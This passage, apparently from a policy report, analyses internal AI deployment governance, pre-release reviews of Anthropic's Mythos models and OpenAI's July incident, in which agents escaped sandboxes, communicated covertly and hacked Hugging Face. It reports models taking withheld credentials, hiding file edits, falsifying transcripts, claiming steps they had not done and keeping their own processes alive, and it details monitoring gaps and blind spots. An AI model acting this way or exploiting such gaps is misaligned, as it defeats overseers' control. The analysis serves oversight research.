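Review takes time, and companies compete partly on speed. Apollo's design limits the delay by exempting weak models from review and by using tiers that let safe work start while the board still blocks riskier uses.

Heron's ten days of tests would hold staff back less than it might seem, because they keep using the previous model in the meantime. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, as in the trend from the last section, a ten-day delay means that the tasks staff can give their model are about 6% shorter. The delays don't add up across snapshots if training continues during the tests. The loss is larger when a new model is a big improvement, and somewhat larger again if slightly weaker tools slow down work on the next model. A board that met only once a month could also extend the delay from ten days to forty. Anthropic's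 first review of this kind, for Mythos Preview, took 24 hours, which barely delays staff but leaves little time to find a fault that shows up in 3 runs out of 400.

Snapshots are harder to handle because the board can't rule on each one if a company saves a promising one every week. It would have to approve a range instead, such as any later version of Heron that scores below 65 on the tasks and shows no new kind of misbehaviour. The team would then decide whether each snapshot falls within that range, so it would regain much of the authority the design had given to the board.

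### Should the government decide?

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, approached the subject from a national security perspective. In *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, Acharya and Delaney share Apollo's concern about models that make rogue copies of themselves or corrupt their successors, but they give more weight to thieves and saboteurs, including foreign states. They think the industry's security is probably not good enough to stop them. They want AI companies to learn from nuclear and biological research, and they want the US government to evaluate more internal systems and use its intelligence to help defend them.

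Their August 2025 commentary for AI Frontiers is more specific. It proposes that the government require companies to report on their most capable internal systems, how they use them, and their security plans. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests frontier models, would test them earlier than just before release. The commentary also asks for standards that grow stricter as models grow more capable, with no exemption for internal models. It does not propose a body that would rule on each model before staff use it. Officials would know about Heron and might test it, but the company would still decide who could use it.

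The government would be involved because companies have too little incentive to protect their models on their own. Strict security is expensive, slows development and may put off talented recruits. Some of the benefit also goes to competitors, for example when one company fixes a flaw in free software that the whole industry uses. Good security takes years to build, so a company that waits for a break-in before acting will be too late. The research institute RAND rates security on a scale from 1 to 5, where level 5 should withstand the world's best attackers. AI Frontiers reports that Google described its Gemini 2.5 model as in line with level 2.

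The same reasoning applies to Apollo's board. A company that accepts a board bears the whole burden, including the delays, while the public and its rivals share the benefit of a safer model. Few companies are therefore likely to adopt a board with real power unless the law requires all of them to. A legal duty would also make the board much harder to dismiss when it says no.

However, security measures can hinder safety staff. A model is harder to steal when fewer people have access to it, so a security department may see an alignment researcher with a helpful-only version as another risk. AI Frontiers suggests that key personnel at some companies might need security clearances, which the United States generally gives only to its own citizens. AI companies hire worldwide, so a clearance rule could exclude some of the people best able to examine a model. Apollo's tiers handle this better because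 they base access on what each person needs for their work.

Putting officials on Apollo's board would combine the two approaches and give the government a vote as well as information. But METR doubted in its essay that society wants a few individuals to decide behind closed doors how to use very powerful AI. That objection could still apply to a small board with government members if the arrangement stayed secret.

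## Access to study a model before staff use it

The testers in the Heron example had a late snapshot, a helpful-only version and ten days. Anthropic's testers had 24 hours with Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026. How much testers can learn depends on how long they have, whether they get the right version of the model, whether they have enough computing power to run it many thousands of times, and whether they can see its reasoning, its internal activity and its training.

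### What testers need to see

Testers should have access to the snapshot that staff are about to use, or one very close to it. An older snapshot leaves more time for testing but may lack faults that later training introduces. Testing only the finished model is too late, because staff will already have used earlier snapshots. Most results in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describe the final snapshot, but nearly all the serious incidents inside the company involved earlier ones. Testers can rehearse on an older snapshot, fix the tests that break, and repeat them on the version that staff will receive. Anthropic concluded after its February review that it should have done this.

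Some checks can happen before training. Anthropic trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards success. A model can learn to exploit loopholes in a grader, so staff look for them in advance. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers Mythos Preview, staff found and fixed many flawed tasks but missed some, and the model trained on those.

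Training records show how a model behaves when it has something to gain. Anthropic used an older model to summarise several hundred thousand of Mythos Preview's training transcripts, and researchers reviewed the summaries. In about 0.05% of training episodes, the model tried to get round network restrictions and download data that would make its task easier, and in about 0.01% it succeeded. A safety team that received only the finished model would have had to discover this tendency without these records.

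The raw chain of thought is the easiest evidence to read, but its value depends on how the company trained the model. If a grader sees the reasoning, it may reward reasoning that merely looks good, which makes the text less useful for catching misbehaviour. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that technical errors had exposed a small fraction of Mythos 5's training episodes to this problem. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company's August risk report covered the same kind of mistake. Testers need to know about such errors before they rely on a chain of thought. The reasoning may also be hard to read. Late in training, Mythos 5's reasoning about one card puzzle turned into invented jargon, odd punctuation and emojis.

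Interpretability researchers need access to a model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it works, to find what the model doesn't write down. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that in Anthropic's behavioural tests, activations indicated that Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts without writing this down. Researchers can also alter activations. If they suppress the pattern linked to suspicion and the model starts to misbehave, its earlier good behaviour probably depended on believing that it was being tested. When Anthropic tried this with Mythos 5, behaviour did not change dramatically, which is reassuring if the researchers had found the right pattern.

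A helpful-only version of a model can reveal abilities that refusals would hide, and it can also be used to test other models. Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.8 to probe Mythos 5, expecting it to be especially good at drawing out misuse.

Evidence this detailed is commercially sensitive, and Anthropic removed some of it from the public *Alignment Risk Update*. It made the removed text available to its Stress-Testing Team and to technical employees more broadly, so people who had not run the tests could criticise the conclusions.

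### The 24-hour review of Mythos Preview

Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic let staff use a snapshot as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Early snapshots could go straight into coding tools with auto mode, a setting that lets an agent take many steps without a person approving each one. Mythos Preview improved so much during training that Anthropic decided to add a step to reduce the risk that a misaligned model would act against the company from inside its systems.

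Anthropic kept the first usable version of the model out of Claude Code and its other internal agent tools for 24 hours. During that time, only a small testing group could use it, and staff from alignment, interpretability and security ran roughly a dozen lightweight checks in parallel.

They ran a larger version of the company's automated behavioural audit, then a variant in which they suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. They also replayed a week of real prompts from Anthropic's internal coding agents and monitored what the new model did, which brought the tests closer to real work. But a replay mostly shows how a model responds at points an earlier agent had reached, and may not show where its own choices would lead over several hours.

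The team also used other checks to decide how far to trust these results. It tested how well the model could evade safeguards and whether it was deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous abilities. It also measured how much reasoning the model could do in a single forward pass, one run of the calculation that produces the next piece of text. A model that can reason more in one pass can plan more without writing anything down. Some staff reviewed the model's recent behaviour in training. Security specialists tried to get it to steal its own weights or the company's root cryptographic keys, on which the security of other keys depends.

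The team combined its findings into a single recommendation, which research leadership reviewed before lifting the block. The testers had early access to the model but did not make the final decision. A single recommendation is quick to act on, but it can hide differences between a dozen checks. Anthropic has published only a summary of the findings.

The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The model refused to help steal weights or keys, even under pressure, and in one case it told the user about a malicious system prompt instead of obeying it. There were also warning signs. The snapshot was clearly better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side task without alerting a monitor, and much better at reasoning in a single pass. It sometimes claimed to have carried out steps it had not, or knowingly submitted incorrect proofs. Anthropic thought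 the model's competence made these faults harder to spot, though still detectable.

The warning signs should have lowered confidence in the reassuring results. If a model is better than its predecessor at getting past a monitor, a clean report from a monitored test is weaker evidence that the model behaved well.

### What the review missed

The most worrying behaviour appeared only after staff began using the model. Early versions searched the memory of running programs for credentials, and in several cases obtained ones that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. One version found a way to edit files it had no permission to change, then made sure the edits would not appear in the project's change history. Another posted internal technical material on a public web page, against the wishes of the employee it was working for. Anthropic says it was not aware of this level of risk when it first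 gave these versions to staff.

The review's main conclusion has held up, since Anthropic still attributes the incidents to reckless attempts to finish a task. But a company needs to protect its servers from recklessness too. Anthropic describes the review as a coarse go/no-go check on the most acute risks, so it could not show which permissions to withhold from a model that passed.

Anthropic's explanation starts with the limits of its tests. The automated auditor has difficulty simulating very long working sessions, and the team needed many of them because the worst behaviour is rare. The deadline also encouraged testers to focus on blatant failures. Testing the model before staff used it, though a precaution, made the tests less realistic, because a small testing group cannot reproduce the variety of work that a whole company gives a model.

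A staged rollout would make that easier. A company could first give the model to a few dozen employees for ordinary work, withhold credentials and write access, and add people as the monitoring results come in. OpenAI did roughly this when it gave some of its staff a model for very long tasks, and it found faults that its tests had missed.

Even a coarse check is better than the earlier practice. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* calls the review an important and overlooked detail. Anthropic thought the review worthwhile despite its limits and promised to repeat it for future models, with rehearsals and more tests inside the tools staff use.

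### Why a short review misses rare behaviour

A completion is one response from a model. If a model does something harmful in a fraction p of its completions, and testers collect n of them, the chance that they see the behaviour at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

For a 95% chance, they need

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

Testers therefore need about 30,000 completions to find something that occurs in 1 of 10,000, and about 1.5 million to find something that occurs twice in a million. The table applies the formula to rates that Anthropic reported for Mythos Preview, mainly its early versions. Most of the rates are upper limits, so testers could need more completions than the table shows.

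| Behaviour | Reported rate | Needed for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to get round network restrictions in training | about 0.05% of training episodes | about 6,000 episodes |
| Trying to get round restrictions during internal use | under 0.01% of completions | at least 30,000 completions |
| Clearly dishonest behaviour during internal use | under 0.0002% of completions | at least 1.5 million completions |
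| Clear attempts to cover up wrongdoing | under one in a million Claude Code transcripts | at least 3 million transcripts |

A team that collected 10,000 completions would have a 63% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 completions, but only a 2% chance of seeing one that occurs twice in a million.

If a behaviour never appears in n trials, testers can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/n. After 30,000 completions without it, the behaviour could still occur as often as once in 10,000, or up to 100 times a day if a company's agents produced a million completions daily.

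The formula assumes that completions are independent, but they are not, because a model that meets an obstacle may try one workaround after another in the same session. If testers draw 30,000 completions from 150 long sessions, they may learn little more than they would from 150 separate trials. This is a serious problem for the long sessions that worried Anthropic.

Testers must also notice the behaviour when it occurs. If a monitor catches only half of the instances, they need twice as many completions, and if the model reliably hides the behaviour, no number is enough. False alarms also take up staff time. If a monitor wrongly flags 1 completion in 1,000, a run of 1.5 million produces 1,500 false alarms, which take 125 hours to read at five minutes each. To finish within a 24-hour review, more than five people would have to read without a break. For comparison, the full alignment assessment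 of Mythos Preview took many hundreds of hours of expert time.

The most important assumption is that the tests resemble real use. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview tried to get round restrictions most often when it lacked needed access or when a bug or outage stopped it from finishing. If the tests contain few such obstacles, even a very large number may reveal no workarounds. Testers can also reduce the number of completions they need by focusing on tasks with such obstacles. If 1 completion in 200 involved such an obstacle, and all the workarounds happened in those completions, the rate among them would be 2%, and testers would need only about 150 of them instead of 30,000.

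It is hard to know in advance what to try to break. Training records are probably the best guide before anyone has used the model. Anthropic saw loosely similar behaviour during Mythos Preview's training, which caused some concern, but could not tell how it would carry over to real use.

A rough estimate from Anthropic's count of incidents suggests that a longer review would have helped only modestly unless the testing team also ran many more tests or aimed them better. If the few dozen significant incidents numbered 36 and were spread evenly over the 42 days before the announcement, staff met a little under one a day. A testing group that produced 1% of the company's normal traffic would have waited nearly four months, on average, for its first. With ordinary use alone, that group would have had about a 1% chance of catching an incident in a one-day review and about an 8% chance in a ten-day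 review.

### Reviews of later models

Anthropic published its account of the February review on 7 April, six weeks after staff got access to the model. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that this was probably too late under the company's policy, which seemed to require a published discussion within 30 days of some internal deployments.

No section on such a review appears in the contents pages of the June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model with different safeguards, or the September card for their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. This is weak evidence that Anthropic stopped holding reviews, because a company can hold one without giving it a section, and what was new in April may have become routine. The April account gave the review's length, the people involved and the faults it missed. Outsiders need those details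 for each new model to judge whether the review is keeping up with the models' abilities.

For the June card, Anthropic made some of its tests more realistic. It ran about 2,900 audit sessions on each model, some of which gave the model a real, isolated computer, copies of the company's own code and the beginnings of actual work sessions. In 86 scenarios, the model took over a real session that offered a particularly good opportunity to undermine Anthropic or its safety work. Anthropic reports that models appear to have trouble telling these setups from real use. This added realism addresses the weakness of the February tests more directly than a longer deadline would.

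Internal use of Mythos 5 still produced situations that a tester would be unlikely to invent. In one case, a faulty setup placed several agents in the same working directory while they solved maths problems. The agents shut down one another's processes and disguised their own to keep them running. Mythos 5 also got round restrictions about as often as Mythos Preview had. But pilot users inside and outside the company reported nothing fully new compared with past models, so staff may have had fewer surprises this time.

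A model may need less review if it is no more capable than one staff already know. In July, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5, so much of what staff knew about the dangers of Fable 5's abilities would also apply to Opus 5, although Opus 5 could still have new faults.

By contrast, Anthropic found its September model, Mythos 5.1, to be among the most capable it had tested at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and at completing hidden tasks without detection. The company took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. If so, testers who could read only its text would be at a growing disadvantage to those who could also study its activations.

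A review before internal use matters most for a model that the company never releases, because there is no public launch before which the company must finish its tests. In August, Anthropic disclosed a model called Model 2 that it has no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. thezvi reports that Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Under Anthropic's practice before February, staff could have started using it based on the tests run during training.

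### Computing power for safety teams

Testers who need a million completions also need the chips to produce them. OpenAI made the best-known promise of computing power to safety staff in July 2023, when it created its Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team was meant to find out how people could keep control of AI systems far more capable than themselves. OpenAI pledged 20% of its existing computing resources to this work and aimed to succeed within four years, according to Fortune (2024).

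*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported the following May that the team never received this computing power, citing people familiar with its work. Quartz, summarising the same reporting, said that leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team's budget never came close to 20%. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Quartz's request for comment. By then both leaders had resigned, and OpenAI had dissolved the team and was folding it into the company's broader research (Goldman, 2024).

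These accounts rely on anonymous sources, and Quartz repeated the story without confirming it independently. A later investigation by *The New Yorker* put the team's share at 1–2% of OpenAI's computing power, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

Because the pledge covered only the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023, the company could have kept its promise while the team's percentage of a growing total fell. But for 1–2% of the total to equal 20% of the mid-2023 amount, OpenAI's computing power would have had to grow ten- to twentyfold in the ten months before the team closed. That is much faster than seems likely, so growth alone can't easily explain the reports.

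The Superalignment team did long-term research, so its computing budget is only indirect evidence of what testers would get before a model's internal launch. Testers need a lot of computing power for a few days, just when their colleagues want the same chips to run the new model. Even with a large annual share, they could run short during those days, especially if they had to ask leadership for more.

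A company could instead give testers priority access to a large share of its chips during each review. With 20% of the chips for three days, testers would have twenty times as much computing power during the review as a team with a steady 1%. Six such reviews a year would use about 1% of the company's annual computing power, the same as the steady share.

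## Seeing what internal agents do

Some of a model's faults appear only after staff give it real work, as happened with Mythos Preview, so safety staff have to keep monitoring a model after it passes its first review. How much they can learn depends on how much of its activity they can see, how soon they can see it, how much they have the capacity to review, and how easily they can understand it.

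Coverage is the share of a model's uses that the company records and checks. A company might check every session with its internal coding agent but none of its training runs. Delay is the time between an agent's action and when someone responsible learns of it. Review capacity is the number of alerts that people can read carefully enough to tell a real problem from a false alarm. Legibility is how clearly an agent's chain of thought shows what it is doing and why. A legible chain of thought doesn't help if nobody checks it, which was OpenAI's main problem in July 2026.

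### The Hugging Face incident

That month, OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company never meant to release was responsible for most of what followed. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that stop its public models from hacking, because they would have hidden the models' full ability. It relied instead on sandboxes, which had no internet access and were supposed to keep the agents apart.

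Some of the tasks in the test, ExploitGym, were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. Agents that got stuck found a way to leave messages for each other in a shared software service, and then a way to reach the internet. They were looking for ways to cheat the test, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report, OpenAI says the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

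Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It contained the attack and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's research systems, which the agents had also attacked. While investigating that alert, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. By 20 July, they had evidence that OpenAI's own agents might be behind the break-in.

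OpenAI already had monitors reading agents' chains of thought in many of its frontier training runs and a significant majority of its internal coding-agent use, but it did not run them on these tests. OpenAI could have seen the break-in coming by running a monitor that only watches, which would not have spoiled the measurement as a safeguard that blocks hacking would.

### Warnings that did not stop the tests

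Some OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier. Agents in training had reached the internet by 26 May. Around that time, an internal team saw the disallowed access and some of the messages. This early sighting is central to Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*.

On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the improvised message board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later, the agents' heavy activity brought the shared service down. Responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the service. They closed the gaps they knew about and let cyber tests resume on 7 July. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board or what it meant, and agents set up a new one the day after the tests resumed.

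Eight weeks passed between the sighting in May and the discovery on 20 July. Wider monitoring would probably have shortened that gap, but limited monitoring does not explain why responders let the run continue in June, when they had the important facts. They had correctly traced the alert to a hacking test, where activity that would be alarming anywhere else can look normal.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its blog post of the same day says they "should have".

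If staff had closed the message board in May, they might have prevented the break-in and also kept a later model from learning as much unauthorised communication. The agents that set up the second message board came from this later model, which OpenAI had trained while the first model was in use. OpenAI later found that serious unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply during one of the later model's training runs, and that training had reinforced it.

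### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI invited two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

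The investigators think the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the right answers, but believed the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

The agents wrote quite openly about all this. One reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and then disregarded the objection. Others withdrew, calling the activity unethical in their chains of thought. OpenAI later ran its monitors on the records and found them very effective at flagging what had happened. The agents' reasoning was readable in July, but monitoring did not cover it.

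The outside investigators found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined. OpenAI says that none of the falsification attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Both can be true if the agents could not alter those logs, but the investigators did not set out to confirm OpenAI's claims.

The investigators also spent only six days on OpenAI's premises, and the company could remove non-public information from their report. Their investigation did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, its planned fixes, or the earlier incidents in training. Outsiders therefore have independent evidence of what the agents did, but only OpenAI's account of why its staff missed it. The investigators acknowledged that their report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, but they stood by their conclusions.

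### OpenAI's wider monitoring

In August, OpenAI began requiring chain-of-thought monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. GPT-5.6 Sol is a public model that was also involved in the July incident. The rule covered all use of Astra with tools.

OpenAI also aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If the alert points to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, responders have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule would help most when responders are unsure, and less in a case like the one on 27 June, when they thought they understood the alert.

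OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. If monitored agents used a tenth of OpenAI's computing power, monitoring them would take another 2% of the total, about as much as the Superalignment team reportedly had for all its research.

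By the end of October, OpenAI had arranged the monitoring in layers, which OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) numbers from 0 to 3. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, an account in Spanish of the same post, explains how they work:

- At layer 0, small classifiers called activation probes look for worrying patterns inside the model. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible, even at the price of many false alarms.
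- At layer 1, another model reads the agent's recent conversation, its chain of thought and its use of tools.
- At layer 2, an investigating agent can read the agent's whole history and run code in a sandbox to work out what happened.
- At layer 3, which OpenAI uses for sensitive work, an automated investigation compares the transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person.

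The checks that use the least compute run on the most traffic, and those that use more run only on what the earlier checks pass on. Without this order, the 20% overhead would probably be much higher.

Diario TI reports that OpenAI now monitors every training run, test and tool-using environment for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, as well as all internal use of Codex and most work by somewhat weaker models. It also reports that METR and Redwood Research tested the version of the monitor used before this expansion and found that it might have failed to review about 10% of the Codex traffic it should have covered between May and July.

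### The replay and the September breach

OpenAI replayed the July records through the new system to see whether it would have helped. Business Today reports that the system would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. Staff could have read the alert the next morning and still had most of a day to act.

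OpenAI ran the replay itself, and nobody has published an independent check of it. The replay also used a case that OpenAI had studied for weeks. During its investigation, the company had used hindsight to make its monitor better at finding the kinds of behaviour involved, so any system built on that work should do well on the same records. A new kind of misbehaviour would be a harder test. A replay also can't establish what people would have done with the alert.

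A breach in September provides better evidence because staff were responding to a live event. During a training run, a model used a network misconfiguration to reach the internet from an environment that should have been offline. OpenAI says its monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the model was still training. The company then paused reinforcement learning on its frontier models.

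That is a great improvement on July, though the account again comes from the company. One quick detection doesn't show how many breaches the monitors miss. OpenAI tests for misses with recorded incidents, simulated attacks and invented transcripts, but its October post gives no numerical detection rates, according to Diario TI.

### What agents can do before anyone looks

Delay matters more for agents than for human employees because agents work fast and in large numbers. Suppose that a company runs 1,000 agents and each takes one action every ten seconds. These numbers are invented. In an hour, the agents take

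1,000 × 3,600 / 10 = 360,000 actions.

If an alert takes 30 minutes to reach responders and they need the full 30 minutes to decide, all of those actions happen before anyone pauses the agents. If the delay is 18 minutes, as in the September case, the agents take 108,000 actions. If the alert arrives at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody reads it until 9 a.m. on Monday, they take about 22.7 million.

Most of the actions would be harmless. If only one agent had gone wrong, a person could probably trace all 360 actions it took in the hour, but in July the behaviour spread from agent to agent. More than 50 agents found the main message board within a few hours of its first message and soon sent over a thousand messages. Metz and Stone report that the agents did much of the later work within 13 hours, so a team that reviewed its logs once a day could have failed to notice most of it until it was over.

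OpenAI's 30-minute target also starts when the system flags a concern, not when the agent acts. If the monitors first flag a problem two hours after the agent acts, OpenAI could meet its target and still not learn of the problem until two and a half hours after the action.

Staff working hours also limit the system. In August, OpenAI described round-the-clock pages for the most severe alerts. According to Diario TI, by the end of October only alerts from frontier training paged responders at any hour. Alerts from most other work came only during office hours, and OpenAI had turned them off for internal Codex use because of false alarms. The main attack on Hugging Face began on a Saturday, outside office hours.

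The Codex exception is the most worrying of these limits, given the access internal coding agents have. OpenAI's monitors check all of this traffic but don't page anyone when they find something.

False alarms are a constraint, though. If the monitors in the example with 1,000 agents wrongly flagged one action in 10,000, they would raise 36 false alarms an hour. At five minutes each, reviewing these would keep three people busy day and night, which would require about 13 full-time employees who did nothing else. After a few weeks of false alarms, even good reviewers might start to close alerts out of habit.

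OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would automatically pause an activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. This would stop agents even if the responder was asleep, but any unanswered false alarm would also stop legitimate work. The safeguard therefore needs accurate monitors even more than a human team does.

### How Anthropic monitors its coding agents

Anthropic also uses separate models to review its internal coding agents' actions offline, after the agents have acted, and people examine the cases those models flag. OpenAI's internal monitoring runs alongside its agents but doesn't delay their actions, so neither system blocks a harmful command before it takes effect. The main practical difference is how soon someone responds. OpenAI has published alert times for some of its work, and outsiders would need the same figures from Anthropic to compare the two.

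Review after the fact works well for some risks. If an agent adds a subtle flaw to training data, a reviewer who finds it the next day can remove it before the next model trains on it. Later review can also reveal patterns across thousands of sessions that no live alert would catch. It is much less useful when an agent takes a password or publishes internal material, as an early version of Mythos Preview did, because the harm may be done within seconds.

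Companies could block more of these actions in advance. OpenAI offers its Codex customers a feature called auto-review, in which another model checks requests for elevated permissions before they take effect. Auto-review did not run in the July tests, but OpenAI later tried it on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. A company could reserve such checks for internal agents' actions that staff cannot easily reverse, and review the rest offline.

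Both companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts they write to include the sort of harm a misaligned agent might do. Anthropic has reported how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but a person may see fewer of them, because a later filter can discard a correct alert. If attacks had to pass three filters and each kept 90% of the real attacks it received, about 73% would reach a reviewer. The reviewer could still misjudge some of them, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June.

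OpenAI has also reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. This is a useful minimum, but employees mostly notice obvious problems, and the monitor is meant to catch the less obvious ones.

### Safeguards that companies leave off

Anthropic disclosed a similar problem in July, the same month as OpenAI's incident. Claude models had hacked three companies during tests while running without the monitoring and classifiers that Anthropic uses on public versions.

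Alan Chan, a researcher at the AI policy think tank GovAI, believes the problem is wider. He told reporters in Washington that "internal safeguards have not been deployed" on some models inside the companies, and that those models may not have had much safety testing. Gioino (2026) reported his comments on 2 October in *We can't trust them completely*. Chan thought missing safeguards were potentially a factor in some of the year's incidents, but did not name one.

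The two companies' own disclosures support him about tests of hacking ability. They do not show that most internal use went unmonitored, since OpenAI was already monitoring a significant majority of its internal coding by July. Each company probably took the most care with ordinary use by employees and trusted the sandbox to contain everything else.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, still prioritizes sandboxes during research, then alignment tests and close monitoring once staff use a model internally. That order is reasonable if OpenAI also monitors the sandboxes. The July agents escaped from a sandbox that OpenAI had tested and validated.

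OpenAI's tests suggest that leaving out ordinary safeguards can make a large difference. In some tests, a model's tendency to attack systems outside its task fell by more than a factor of 100 when it ran with the standard instructions and software that customers get. OpenAI designed the tests after the incident, and they cover only one kind of misbehaviour, so these safeguards may help less in other cases.

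### Monitors that are AI models themselves

Using AI models to review agents has its own weaknesses. The outside investigators of the July incident had about 1,300 very long transcripts. They delegated much of the analysis to what they called "often-unreliable AI agents", using roughly $400,000 in API credits. Chan called such tools "super, super unreliable".

How much a monitor catches depends heavily on the model it runs on. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's monitors caught significantly more when they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol than on two other versions of GPT-5.6. OpenAI acknowledges that the comparison favours Sol, because staff had tuned the monitor's instructions for it. Even so, the result suggests that a company cannot save much by choosing a less capable monitor.

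If Sol monitors a more capable model such as Astra, it may not be able to interpret everything that model does. Using Astra to monitor itself would close the gap in ability, but two copies of one model are likely to miss some of the same problems. A company can reduce this risk by using several different monitors and having people check a sample of the cases that every monitor cleared, though these checks would take up still more of its review capacity.

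### Less readable reasoning

All these monitors work best when the agent's chain of thought is informative. OpenAI's earlier study *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that most frontier reasoning models were fairly, though not perfectly, monitorable. Monitors that could read the chain of thought did far better than those that saw only actions and final outputs. Longer reasoning also helped, perhaps because it gave the monitor more to read.

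Astra is harder to monitor. In a statement quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI says it takes the decline in monitorability "very seriously". If later models decline by a similar amount, it expects that it would soon be much less confident that its current system can detect many kinds of misaligned behaviour. It is studying whether future training can reverse the change. Anthropic saw a related warning sign in Mythos 5.1.

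OpenAI can therefore conclude less from the July replay. The agents in those records discussed their plans in plain words, and a monitor that caught them might miss an Astra agent that did the same things but wrote less about them. The September case is more recent, but an agent that reaches a forbidden part of the internet also leaves traces in its actions, so detecting it may not depend much on legible reasoning. A model that quietly weakened an experiment might not leave such traces.

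Grading the chain of thought during training could make the problem worse, so when a monitor flags an example, OpenAI neither changes the reward nor removes the example. The misbehaviour may therefore still earn a reward, as it did for the model behind the July incident. OpenAI is trying to reduce this by using more graders that judge how a model completed a task as well as whether it succeeded.

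Activation probes are one alternative, because they do not depend on what the model writes. OpenAI is still finding out whether they can detect new kinds of misalignment. In the meantime, it sends a random 5% of the traffic that the probes do not flag to the next layer. If each piece of traffic is selected independently, a problem that the probes never detect would have to appear in 59 pieces for the next layer to have a 95% chance of receiving at least one. That layer is a model that reads the chain of thought, so it might still miss the problem in a piece it receives.

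## Who decides on internal use under company rules

On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff traced an alert to a hacking test and let the test continue. The company's rules determine whether such staff may stop a test on their own authority and who may restart it. The published rules describe how a company approves a model in much more detail than how it stops one.

### Five grades of authority

Heron, the invented coding agent from the account of Apollo's design, sometimes deletes logs. What an alignment team can do about that depends on which of these powers it has:

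- The right to advise. The team can warn the head of research, who may give Heron to staff anyway.
- The right to require a review before use. Staff cannot have Heron until the team has tested it and reported. Once the report is in, the head of research may go ahead however bad the results are.
- A veto. The team can refuse, and Heron stays out of use unless someone has the power to overrule the team.
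- Stop authority. The team can halt Heron after staff have started using it, without asking a manager first.
- The power to decide when a stopped model may resume. Without it, the team could suspend Heron on Saturday evening and find it running again on Sunday morning.

These powers also differ in what happens if the team does nothing, perhaps because it has too much work. If the team has only a veto, staff can use Heron without the team ever examining it, whereas a required review keeps Heron out of use until the team completes it. Similarly, if the team decides when a stopped model can resume, the model stays stopped until the team acts. A company that wants to stay cautious when its safety staff are busy should therefore require their explicit approval.

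### OpenAI's framework of April 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three abilities that could lead to severe harm: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research, which OpenAI calls AI self-improvement. Severe harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each ability has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High significantly increases a known risk, while one that reaches Critical could cause harm in a way that has no ready precedent.

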